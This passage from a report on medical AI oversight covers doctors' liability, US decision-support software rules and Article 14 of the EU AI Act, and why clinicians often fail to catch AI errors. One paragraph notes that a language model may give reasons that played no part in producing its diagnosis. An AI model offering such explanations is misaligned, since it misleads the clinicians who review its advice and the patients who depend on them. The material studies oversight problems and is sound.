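Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to real courts because they read a short description, without lawyers or expert witnesses, and most real malpractice cases settle before trial. According to Bettelheim, there are few precedents on how AI changes a doctor's liability. But the catch rate depends on what doctors expect to happen, and they have reason to expect most of the blame. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards under which the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur"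 from using AI.

In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable, because the developer's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

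NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 to seek laws protecting doctors who decline to follow an AI's recommendation. The association also wants vendors to pay when a defective product harms a patient. Legal protection for doctors would weaken their incentive to defer to the AI. It would also cover doctors who overrule correct advice, so it could raise the wrongful override rate as well as the catch rate.

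### What US and EU rules assume

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to an article in BMJ Future Health (2026). The article adds that these clinicians are already working at the limits of their time and attention.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let a professional independently review the basis of its recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the emergency doctor's X-ray model is a device whether or not she can review its reasoning. The review test matters more for tools that work from text and patient records.

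The FDA updated its guidance on such software in January 2026. An emergency physician who works for an AI company writes in the Los Angeles Times article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) that the change lets AI tools assist doctors with less oversight. The article's example of exempt software is a tool that warns of a dangerous drug interaction. This example fits the test well because a doctor can look up the interaction before signing the prescription.

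A language model's diagnosis fits less well, because the reasons the model gives may have played no part in producing it. A doctor can still judge whether those reasons support the diagnosis, but she is reviewing an argument for it that may not be its basis. She also might not have time to review every recommendation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out how people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones. It was due to apply to the first of these systems in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

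Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term used in the article itself.

In experiments, awareness has not been enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice. Such advice still misled the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial and the sceptical radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment.

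Clinicians may also misinterpret a model's output, as some did with the heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Article 14 gives clinicians the means to disregard the output but no protection if they turn out to be wrong. The German physicians' ratings suggest that this lack of protection could matter in European courts too.

Neither Article 14 nor the US review test sets a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. A system could satisfy either rule even if the clinicians using it corrected few of its errors.

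The legal scholar Nicholson Price also sees a gap between the rules and the conditions clinicians work in. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he argues that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially where money is short. For now, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited tasks, with training and continued monitoring. In the long run, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that has to work safely without constant clinician supervision.

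That would require someone to look for errors across many patients. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do this monitoring, because hospitals cannot easily find the flaws in an opaque model themselves. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The FDA is still considering whether AI devices need a new framework.
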